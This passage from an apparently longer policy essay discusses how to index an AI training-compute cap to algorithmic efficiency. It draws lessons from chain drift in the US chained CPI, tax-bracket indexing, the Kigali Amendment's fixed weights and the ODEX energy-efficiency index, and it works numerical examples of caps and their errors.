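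The preliminary formula probably failed because it assumes that people buy more of what becomes relatively cheaper. When air fares and hotel prices fell that spring, people bought far less of both because they could not or would not travel. The final index therefore gave little weight to the falling prices and more to food. An efficiency index might suffer a similar shock if a new method greatly reduced the compute needed to reach one target just as developers lost interest in that target.

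### Eighteen years of drift

In 2021, economists at the Bureau published a thorough test of the C-CPI-U for chain drift. They recalculated the index from December 1999 to December 2017, a period in which the Bureau's sample of areas did not change. Their chained Törnqvist index rose by 39.9%, close to the 39.5% rise in the published C-CPI-U.

They then compared it with direct indices and with a multilateral index that uses all 217 months at once. The multilateral comparison gave a drift of 0.11% a year, or 2.1% in all. The direct comparisons depended on which month served as the base:

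| Comparison index | Level in December 2017 | Chained index relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral, all months | 137.0 | 2.1% higher |
| Direct, base December 1999 | 133.3 | 5.0% higher |
| Direct, base January 2000 | 140.2 | 0.2% lower |

The levels are comparable with the chained index, which rose from 100 to 139.9. Moving the base by one month removed nearly all of the apparent drift. The gap also depended on the end month. With December 1999 as the base, the chained index was 4.4% above the direct one in December 2016 but only 2.0% above it a month later.

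Christmas shopping is a likely reason. A direct comparison of one December with another gives a large weight at both ends to electronics, toys and other presents, many of which fell steadily in price over the period. The result is accurate for a December basket but represents the rest of the year badly. Drift measured against a direct comparison can therefore come from an unusual base period rather than from chaining. A regulator would have the same difficulty if its first year were full of runs aimed at a fashionable benchmark.

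The economists also applied Walsh's test, which adds a final link back to the starting data and checks whether the product of all the links is 1. For a Törnqvist index, this gives the same answer as comparing the chained index with the direct one, because the final link is the reciprocal of the direct index. They ran the test for every pair of starting and ending months. Drift averaged 0.05% a year, with a median of zero, and was upward in about half of the pairs.

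A monthly chained Laspeyres index did far worse. Its drift averaged 1.00% a year and was upward in 99% of the pairs. At that rate, the index would overstate the price level by 10% after ten years and by about 20% after eighteen. It used the same prices and spending records, so the difference comes from the formula.

Some of the remedies made less difference than one might expect from theory. Törnqvist indices with annual and monthly links differed little. With the 2000 average set to 100, the annually linked index reached 137.1 in 2017, and the monthly linked index averaged 136.7 that year. Multilateral indices with rolling windows of 13, 24 or 36 months ended between 139.8 and 140.2, close to the ordinary chained index, while the full multilateral calculation gave 137.0. Short windows evidently did not remove a drift that had built up over eighteen years, whichever splice the economists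 used.

### Fruit, televisions and computers

The total error is small, but parts of the index have large errors. The economists compared chained and direct Törnqvist indices for 70 classes of spending. The two agreed to within about 5% in roughly three-quarters of the classes but differed by more than 10% in 11% of them.

Fresh fruit had the worst downward drift. The chained index shows its price falling by 24% over the eighteen years, while the direct index shows a rise of 37%. The rolling multilateral indices also show a rise of 30% or more, so the chained figure is almost certainly wrong. Fruit prices swing with the seasons and purchases swing with them, which is the bouncing that Szulc described.

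The largest upward drift was in technology, the part of a household's budget most like a falling compute requirement. Prices of video and audio goods and services fell 51% according to the direct index but only 19% according to the chained index, which ended 63% higher than the direct one. Information technology prices fell 83% according to the direct index and 79% according to the chained index, which ended 25% higher.

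If an efficiency index drifted like the one for video and audio, it would understate progress and leave the cap 63% too high. But that figure comes from a direct comparison over eighteen years, which uses spending from only the first and last months, in categories whose contents changed almost completely. Measured against a multilateral index, the drift was 26% for video and audio and 12% for information technology. Much of the gap between the chained and direct indices may therefore reflect outdated weights rather than a fault in the chain.

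City indices also drifted more than the national one. In the direct comparisons, the chained index for Baltimore, Portland and San Diego ended at least 10% too high. The economists suspect small samples, because an unusual price in one shop affects a city's index more than the country's. They could not rule out other causes. Measured against a multilateral index, most cities' indices drifted by no more than about 3%.

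All of these results concern the second stage of the calculation, in which the Bureau combines the elementary indices. The economists took those indices as given, so their comparisons could not detect drift inside an elementary index as individual products come and go, which would affect both sides. The barcode data that Fox and colleagues used show that drift among individual products can be much larger, so the figure of 0.11% a year does not indicate what would happen if a regulator linked individual benchmarks.

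### A provisional number in tax law

Before Congress adopted the C-CPI-U, the Congressional Research Service thought revisions were the main obstacle to using it. The CPI-U is final when the Bureau publishes it, so a law can refer to it without ambiguity. Legal adjustments based on the chained index would have to wait for the final value or rely on an estimate that could change up to two years later. A pension tied to the interim rate for 2009 would have risen by 3.8% instead of 2.5%. The Service also expected pensioners and taxpayers to resist the change, because the chained index usually rises more slowly.

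The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 nevertheless indexed federal income-tax brackets to the C-CPI-U, though Congress left Social Security benefits on an older index for wage earners. Because the C-CPI-U is revised, section 1(f) of the Internal Revenue Code sets a cutoff date for the values used. Each tax year's adjustment uses the average index for the twelve months ending in the previous August, based on the latest values available when the Bureau publishes its initial figure for that August. Nearly all twelve values are still preliminary then.

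The section does not provide for recalculating past thresholds when the Bureau revises those values, so taxpayers keep the thresholds that applied when they earned their income. However, the next year's adjustment is calculated from the base year again, using the latest values available at that time, so the old error does not carry into future thresholds.

The law also had to join the new index to the old one, because some amounts in the tax code already had a base year before 2016. For an amount with base year B, the threshold in tax year y is in effect

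threshold_y = original amount × (CPI-U_2016 / CPI-U_B) × (C-CPI-U_(y−1) / C-CPI-U_2016)

This is a chain with two links that meet in 2016. The thresholds did not jump when the rule changed, but any amount by which the CPI-U overstated inflation before 2016 remains in them permanently.

The gap between the two indices varies from year to year. From 2000 to 2011, the CPI-U rose faster than the final C-CPI-U by an average of 0.28 percentage points a year, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Budget Office assumed a gap of 0.25 points for its projections in 2013. In 2020 the gap averaged only 0.16 points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At 0.25 points a year, a threshold that follows the chained index is about 2.5% lower after ten years than one that follows the CPI-U.

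### Rules that a cap could borrow

A statute could solve the legal problem with revised efficiency figures by setting each year's cap from the values published on a stated day. A developer who stayed under that cap would remain compliant whatever researchers found later. The statute could also require the regulator to recalculate from the base year every time, as the tax code does.

Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, the first year's gain is announced as 3×, and better data later reduce it to 2.5×. If the second year's link is 3×, the tax code's method gives a total gain of 7.5× and a cap of 1.33 × 10^23 FLOP. A law that divided last year's cap by this year's link would keep the unrevised 3×, giving a total of 9× and a cap of 1.11 × 10^23 FLOP. That cap and every later one would be 17% too low because of a known error.

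The join at 2016 is a useful model for replacing a measurement method. A regulator switching capability scales could calculate both for the same year and link them there. The cap would not jump, but the old method's error would stay in the index. A regulator with reason to distrust that method should first check it against a direct comparison.

Linking no more often than necessary is also sensible. The Bureau's experience with fruit shows that seasonal swings can accumulate through monthly links, which are unnecessary when the cap changes once a year. The Törnqvist results suggest that annual linking would bring only a modest benefit for a well-behaved aggregate, but it would require considerably fewer experiments.

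A regulator would find the Bureau's test for drift harder to copy. The Bureau could compare 1999 with 2017 because its categories were broad enough to last. For example, "Video and audio" remained in the index while the machines in that category changed. A regulator could define similarly durable categories, such as programming or mathematics, and replace the benchmarks within them. The upper level of the index would then be easy to test for drift, but old and new benchmarks would have to be linked at a lower level, which the Bureau's tests did not cover.

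### Small changes and large samples

The C-CPI-U has low drift partly because most prices change little. If one price rises by 2% and another falls by 2%, the arithmetic mean of their ratios exceeds the geometric mean by only 0.02%. If one compute requirement falls fourfold in a year and another twofold, the harmonic and geometric means of the two multipliers differ by 6%. Formulas that give nearly the same result for consumer prices can therefore give quite different compute caps.

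Even computer prices, which fall unusually fast, fall much more slowly than a compute requirement that drops threefold a year. The information technology index took eighteen years to fall by about four-fifths. The compute requirement would fall by the same proportion in about a year and a half.

The Bureau also has far more data. If 80,000 prices each had an independent error of 20% and equal weight, their average would typically be wrong by less than 0.1%. With only five performance targets and the same assumptions, the typical error would be 9%. The Bureau's real errors are larger than this example suggests, because its weights are unequal and its samples overlap, but the gap is still large. Revisions to the C-CPI-U mostly correct the weights, while revisions to an efficiency index would often correct measurements, such as estimates of a model's training compute, and a substitution formula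 cannot predict those corrections.

Delay distorts a compute cap far more than a tax threshold. With inflation at 2% a year, waiting an extra year for final data leaves a tax threshold about 2% out of date. If efficiency triples every year, the same wait leaves a cap three times too high, and the Bureau's original schedule of 14 to 25 months would leave it about 3.6 to 10 times too high. The Congressional Research Service could reasonably worry that a preliminary price index was too uncertain to use in law, but a regulator with a preliminary efficiency estimate that might be 20% wrong would usually do better to apply it at once than to keep last year's cap.

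## A ten-year cap under each construction

The methods described so far can produce very different caps from the same algorithms. The invented series of five generations, in which every gain grows with the scale of training, illustrates this. Suppose it covers ten years, with a new generation every two years, and the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP.

The fifth generation needs 17 times less compute than the base-year algorithm to match base-year performance, so a cap that holds this performance fixed ends at 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Chaining links from each generation's largest runs would give a gain of 256× and a cap of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Measured at the performance of the fifth generation's largest run, the gain is about 15,000× and the cap is 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

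Averaging still gives caps more than twenty times too low to keep the base-year limit. Fisher's formula gives 506×, and a GEKS index that applies it to every pair of generations gives about 370×.

| Construction | Year-ten cap (FLOP) | What it holds constant | Data it needs | Likely error in the cap | How the error grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, base-year performance | 5.9 × 10^22 | Base-year capability | The base-year model, its compute, and the smallest current run that matches it | Too high for capabilities that were out of reach in the base year | Does not have to grow with time |
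| Chained, at the previous cap | 5.9 × 10^22 | Base-year capability, one step at a time | Old and new recipes tested for every link | Too low if poor tuning of old recipes inflates the gains | With the square root of the number of links if random, in proportion to it if constant |
| Chained, at the largest runs | 3.9 × 10^21 | No fixed capability | Compute and scores of leading models | Too low if gains grow with scale, too high if they shrink | As above, plus a scale error in every link |
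| GEKS, all generations | 2.7 × 10^21 | An average over all generations | Every pair of generations | As above | Random errors partly average out, but shared bias remains |
| Direct Fisher | 2.0 × 10^21 | A midpoint between base-year and final capability | Both direct comparisons | As above | With the length of the extrapolation |
| Direct, final performance | 6.7 × 10^19 | Final capability | The base-year recipe at about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP, or an extrapolation | As above | With the length of the extrapolation |

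The largest runs in this example keep growing, which a binding cap would prevent. If every developer obeyed the cap, the largest run would be close to it, and the two chained methods would nearly agree. The danger is that a regulator might take links from historical data or from countries outside the agreement, where runs are much larger.

With several targets, the cap also depends on the choice of weights. When one requirement fell 4× a year and another 2×, with equal shares of compute each year, the direct gains over ten years ranged from 2,046× to 524,800×. The corresponding caps are 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP under Laspeyres, 1.9 × 10^18 under Paasche and 3.1 × 10^19 under Fisher. Chaining narrows the range of caps to between 5.5 × 10^19 and 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

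### A cap that may fall but never rise

Since an efficiency index should never fall, legislators might forbid the cap to rise:

K_t = min(K_(t−1), K_0/E_t)

This rule prevents false reversals but preserves the errors that cause them. If the regulator overestimates the gain in year 4, the cap falls too far, and a correct estimate in year 5 cannot raise it. The cap then stays where it is until true progress catches up with the overestimate.

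The harm depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the regulator makes a new direct comparison every year, and the errors in the logarithms of the estimated gains are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two years' errors then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. If true efficiency triples every year, the index has only about a 0.5% chance of falling from one year to the next. If it grows 1.2× a year, the chance is 33%.

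Progress catches up with a 35% overestimate, a typical error here, in about three months at 3× a year and twenty months at 1.2×. The geometric mean of the year-ten cap is less than 0.1% too low at the faster rate and about 12% too low at the slower one. If progress stopped altogether, the largest of ten errors would in effect set the cap, which would typically be 37% too low.

A regulator could instead apply the one-way rule to the links, by treating every measured loss of efficiency as zero. This is much worse. If the true yearly gain in logarithms is μ and the link error has a standard deviation of σ, the average link becomes

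μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. At 1.2× a year, μ is 0.182. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.232, and the excess of 0.05 adds up to 0.5 over ten years. The index is then about 1.65 times too high. The true gain would be 6.2×, but the index would show 10.2×, and the cap would be 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^23. Without any progress at all, the index would still rise to 3.3×.

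This error never corrects itself, because the index counts every recovery after ignoring the loss that preceded it. The rule also stops errors from cancelling when two links share a measurement. If each year's compute requirement has an independent error of 0.3 and is used in both links, the one-way rule for links inflates the ten-year index by a factor of about 2.5. The one-way rule for caps, applied to the same measurements, inflates it by only 13%. A statute that forbids the cap from rising should therefore still let the underlying index fall.

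### The choice between a strict and a loose cap

One reason to want a one-way cap is that it errs on the strict side. Scher and colleagues argue that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. They add that once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm in use, governments would have to control how people run models as well as train them, which would require more invasive measures.

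Efficiency may also keep rising under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on operations or hardware. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used to develop innovations is growing, and if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take about 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level might slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow progress substantially, because researchers may miss methods whose advantage appears only in large runs.

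A strict cap prohibits models that legislators were willing to allow, and it is harder to enforce. Running at full speed, a single H100 would need almost two years to exceed the cap of 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about six weeks to exceed 3.9 × 10^21 and nineteen hours to exceed 6.7 × 10^19. The last two caps are also below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22, so inspectors would have to monitor runs that the treaty does not require them to monitor.

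*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that governments could detect most unconcealed facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, mainly because satellites can see the cooling equipment, but cautions that this figure rests on a single open study. A facility with the equivalent of 100 H100s fits in a twelve-metre container and has ordinary-looking air conditioning. At full speed, it could perform 10^24 operations in about four months, so enforcing even the starting cap requires more than satellite images. It could perform 5.9 × 10^22 operations in a week. As the relevant facilities shrink, Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring known chips and tracking new ones to remain more effective than searching for hidden facilities.

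*The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A looser cap would not prevent that, because better algorithms would cause it. But it would save inspectors time on small runs that pose no danger.

The case for a looser cap is strongest if progress under a cap is slower than 3× a year, as Forethought expects. A schedule based on 3× would then ban a growing number of harmless models each year. A government facing a much stricter limit than it had accepted would also have a reason to leave the agreement.

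An index that is too low may do more or less harm than one that is too high. Suppose it does nine times as much harm for errors of the same size in logarithms, and that harm grows in proportion to the error. The regulator then minimises expected harm by choosing an index with a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true gain. With ten independent links that each have an error of 0.2, the regulator would divide the cap by a further 2.2. With one direct comparison that has an error of 0.2, the extra factor would be only 1.3.

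An explicit margin is better than a formula that happens to be strict. Chained Paasche may give a lower cap than chained Laspeyres, but how much lower depends on which targets developers pursue. Governments can negotiate over a published margin and change it when they learn more.

### Links, scales and checks

How often to link depends on how fast efficiency grows. Suppose again that each link has an independent error of 0.2, whatever period it covers. Ten yearly links would have a 95% range of a factor of 3.5 on either side of the true gain, while five two-year links would have a range of a factor of 2.4. But if efficiency grows 3× a year, a cap that stays fixed for two years is nine times too high by the end. At 1.2× a year, it is only 44% too high, and the true gain in one year is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. So yearly links make sense at the faster rate and two-year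 links at the slower one. Either schedule needs an exception for a sudden gain such as the 7.2-fold one attributed to the transformer.

The law must also define the base year. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to become more capable between when the agreement is drafted and when it takes effect. If governments took two years to ratify it and the index started only then, a 3× annual rate would allow nine times the effective compute the drafters intended. To prevent this, the index should start from the date of the evidence used to choose the cap.

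The natural scale for each test is the previous cap, but tests at that scale are expensive. Suppose the regulator in the five-generation example saves money by testing every link at one-hundredth of the previous cap. The measured ten-year gain is then 2.6× instead of 17×, which leaves the cap 6.6 times too high. The same kind of effect is much larger in Gundlach and colleagues' curves, which imply that total progress from 2012 to 2023 could be only about 20× at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360× at about 10^22 FLOP, the level the compute trend among notable models had reached by 2023.

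Small runs are still useful if researchers test several sizes and estimate how the gain changes between them. At least one test should use the full compute allowed under the cap, because researchers cannot tell from small runs alone whether the fitted curve holds at larger sizes.

A direct check has errors too, so it should not always replace the chain. If each of five links and the check has a standard error of 0.2 in natural log units, the discrepancy between the chain and the check has a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.49. Chance would then produce a discrepancy larger than a factor of 2.6 only about 5% of the time. If the discrepancy is smaller than that, the regulator could weight the two estimates by their accuracy. If it is larger, the links probably share a bias, and the check should override them if researchers can reproduce its result. The check should also override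 links calculated by multiplying the gains from separately tested changes, because those gains can overlap.

A regulator could also check the cap without retraining any models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models to find both falls in the compute needed for a fixed capability and rises in capability at a fixed amount of compute. A regulator could adapt the second approach by testing the best lawful model against the preserved base-year model. If the new model is clearly more capable, the cap is too high, even if the size of the excess is unknown.

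Such a test comes too late to stop developers from training the model, so it can supplement a compute cap but not replace it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* favours compute limits partly because governments can enforce them before a dangerous model exists. It also notes that compute tracks capability more closely when governments restrict algorithmic progress, which is when there is the least algorithmic progress for the index to measure.

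### Proposals without a formula

None of the compute-cap proposals published in 2025 and 2026 appears to specify an index formula. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Four set fixed limits on training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The other four focus on verification and leave the limit open. The starting limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000, about as much as the year-ten caps in the table above.

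One of the two 10^27 proposals, Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, for example because developers could offer provable guarantees. The agency would decide the size of each change. Unlike a one-way cap, this limit could rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

Two environmental policies use written rules of this kind. One sets legal limits with fixed weights, and the other tracks efficiency with a chained index.

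### Fixed weights in the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 lowers national limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) sets out the main schedule for industrialised countries. From 2019 to 2023, their HFC consumption could not exceed 90% of a baseline. The limit fell to 60% in 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036.

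To add gases together, each country multiplies the quantity of each gas by its global warming potential, the warming it causes over a century relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. The treaty lists these weights and requires every country to use them. They come from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to OzonAction's *Introduction to the Kigali Amendment*, a fact sheet from the UN's ozone programme.

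Governments adopted these weights even though newer ones were available. OzonAction's *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants* gives the treaty weight of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, as 1,430, compared with 1,300 in the IPCC's 2014 report. Later ozone-layer assessments hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put it at 1,360 in 2018 and 1,470 in 2022. If the treaty had updated its weights with each new estimate, a country's calculated consumption could have fallen and risen again without any change in the gases it used.

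The fixed weights also prevent chain drift. If w is a gas's weight and q the quantity consumed, total consumption is Σ w·q, so the product of its year-to-year ratios equals the ratio of current to baseline consumption. An error that inflated every weight by 10% would not affect the percentage limits, because it would raise baseline and current consumption by the same proportion. Errors in the weights matter only when they change the weight of one gas relative to another.

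The treaty allows governments to adjust the weights. Several of the older refrigerants in its lists have no warming value and count as zero until governments agree on one. A compute cap that treated new targets this way would ignore a new capability until the parties assigned it a weight.

A regulator could copy the Kigali Amendment's fixed weights but not its fixed schedule. The warming effect of a gas changes little, and the treaty weight for HFC-134a is within about 10% of each of the other estimates above. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, it drops by almost that much in a month. The Kigali limits take seventeen years to reach 15% of the baseline, but a compute cap falling at that rate would reach the same share of its starting level in about 21 months. Governments could fix the weight of each capability for several years, but someone would have to keep measuring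 the compute each capability requires.

### ODEX and the chained approach

ODEX is an index that measures progress in energy efficiency in Europe and does not set a legal limit. The French agency ADEME coordinates the project that produces it, which has forty partners, mainly national energy agencies (ODYSSEE-MURE, 2023). The European Environment Agency's *Odyssee energy efficiency index (ODEX) (EU-27)* applies the same method to the European Union as a whole.

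ODYSSEE-MURE's *Definition of ODEX indicators in ODYSSEE data base* compares the energy used this year with the energy that this year's activity would have required at last year's efficiency. Let A be the activity in a sector, such as tonnes of steel, and U the energy used per unit of activity. The link is

I_t / I_(t−1) = Σ A_t · U_t / Σ A_t · U_(t−1)

This is a Paasche price index with U as the price, so ODEX is a chained Paasche index. ODYSSEE-MURE prefers chaining to a fixed base year because the conditions in that year would strongly influence every later result, but it acknowledges that the chained index differs from a direct comparison. In the two-target compute example, the chained Paasche index showed a 12.73× gain when both targets had gained 10×. The drift in ODEX is probably much smaller because energy use per unit usually changes by only a few percent a year.

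Mistakes can also be hard to notice when changes are small. The definition's simplified two-industry example averages the ratios of energy use directly, although the formula requires an average of their inverses. The third-year index is about 88.7 with direct averaging and 88.5 with the formula. If two compute requirements with equal current shares fell fourfold and twofold, the same mistake would change the gain from 3× to 2.67×.

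Measured gains also depend on how sectors are defined. If a cement industry switches from a wet process to a more efficient dry one, ODEX counts the switch as a gain only if both processes belong to the same sector. A compute index should therefore define targets by performance rather than by method, or the switch from LSTMs to transformers would not count as progress.

ODYSSEE-MURE smooths the index by averaging each year with the years before and after it. The latest year's average covers only two years because the following year's data isn't available yet. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, an arithmetic average would make the latest cap twice as high as it should be. Adding the third year's data would still leave it 44% too high. Averaging the logarithms would remove the error from the three-year average but not from the two-year one.

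Factories often use more energy per tonne in a recession because their equipment runs below capacity, even though the equipment is no less efficient. ODYSSEE-MURE therefore publishes a one-way version of ODEX, the "technical" index, which holds a sector's energy use per unit constant whenever the observed figure rises. The definition does not specify whether the next link starts from the constant figure or the observed one. The index stays flat until observed use falls below the constant figure if the link starts there, but starting from the observed figure counts the recovery as new progress, the same error that inflated the compute index by a factor of 1.65.
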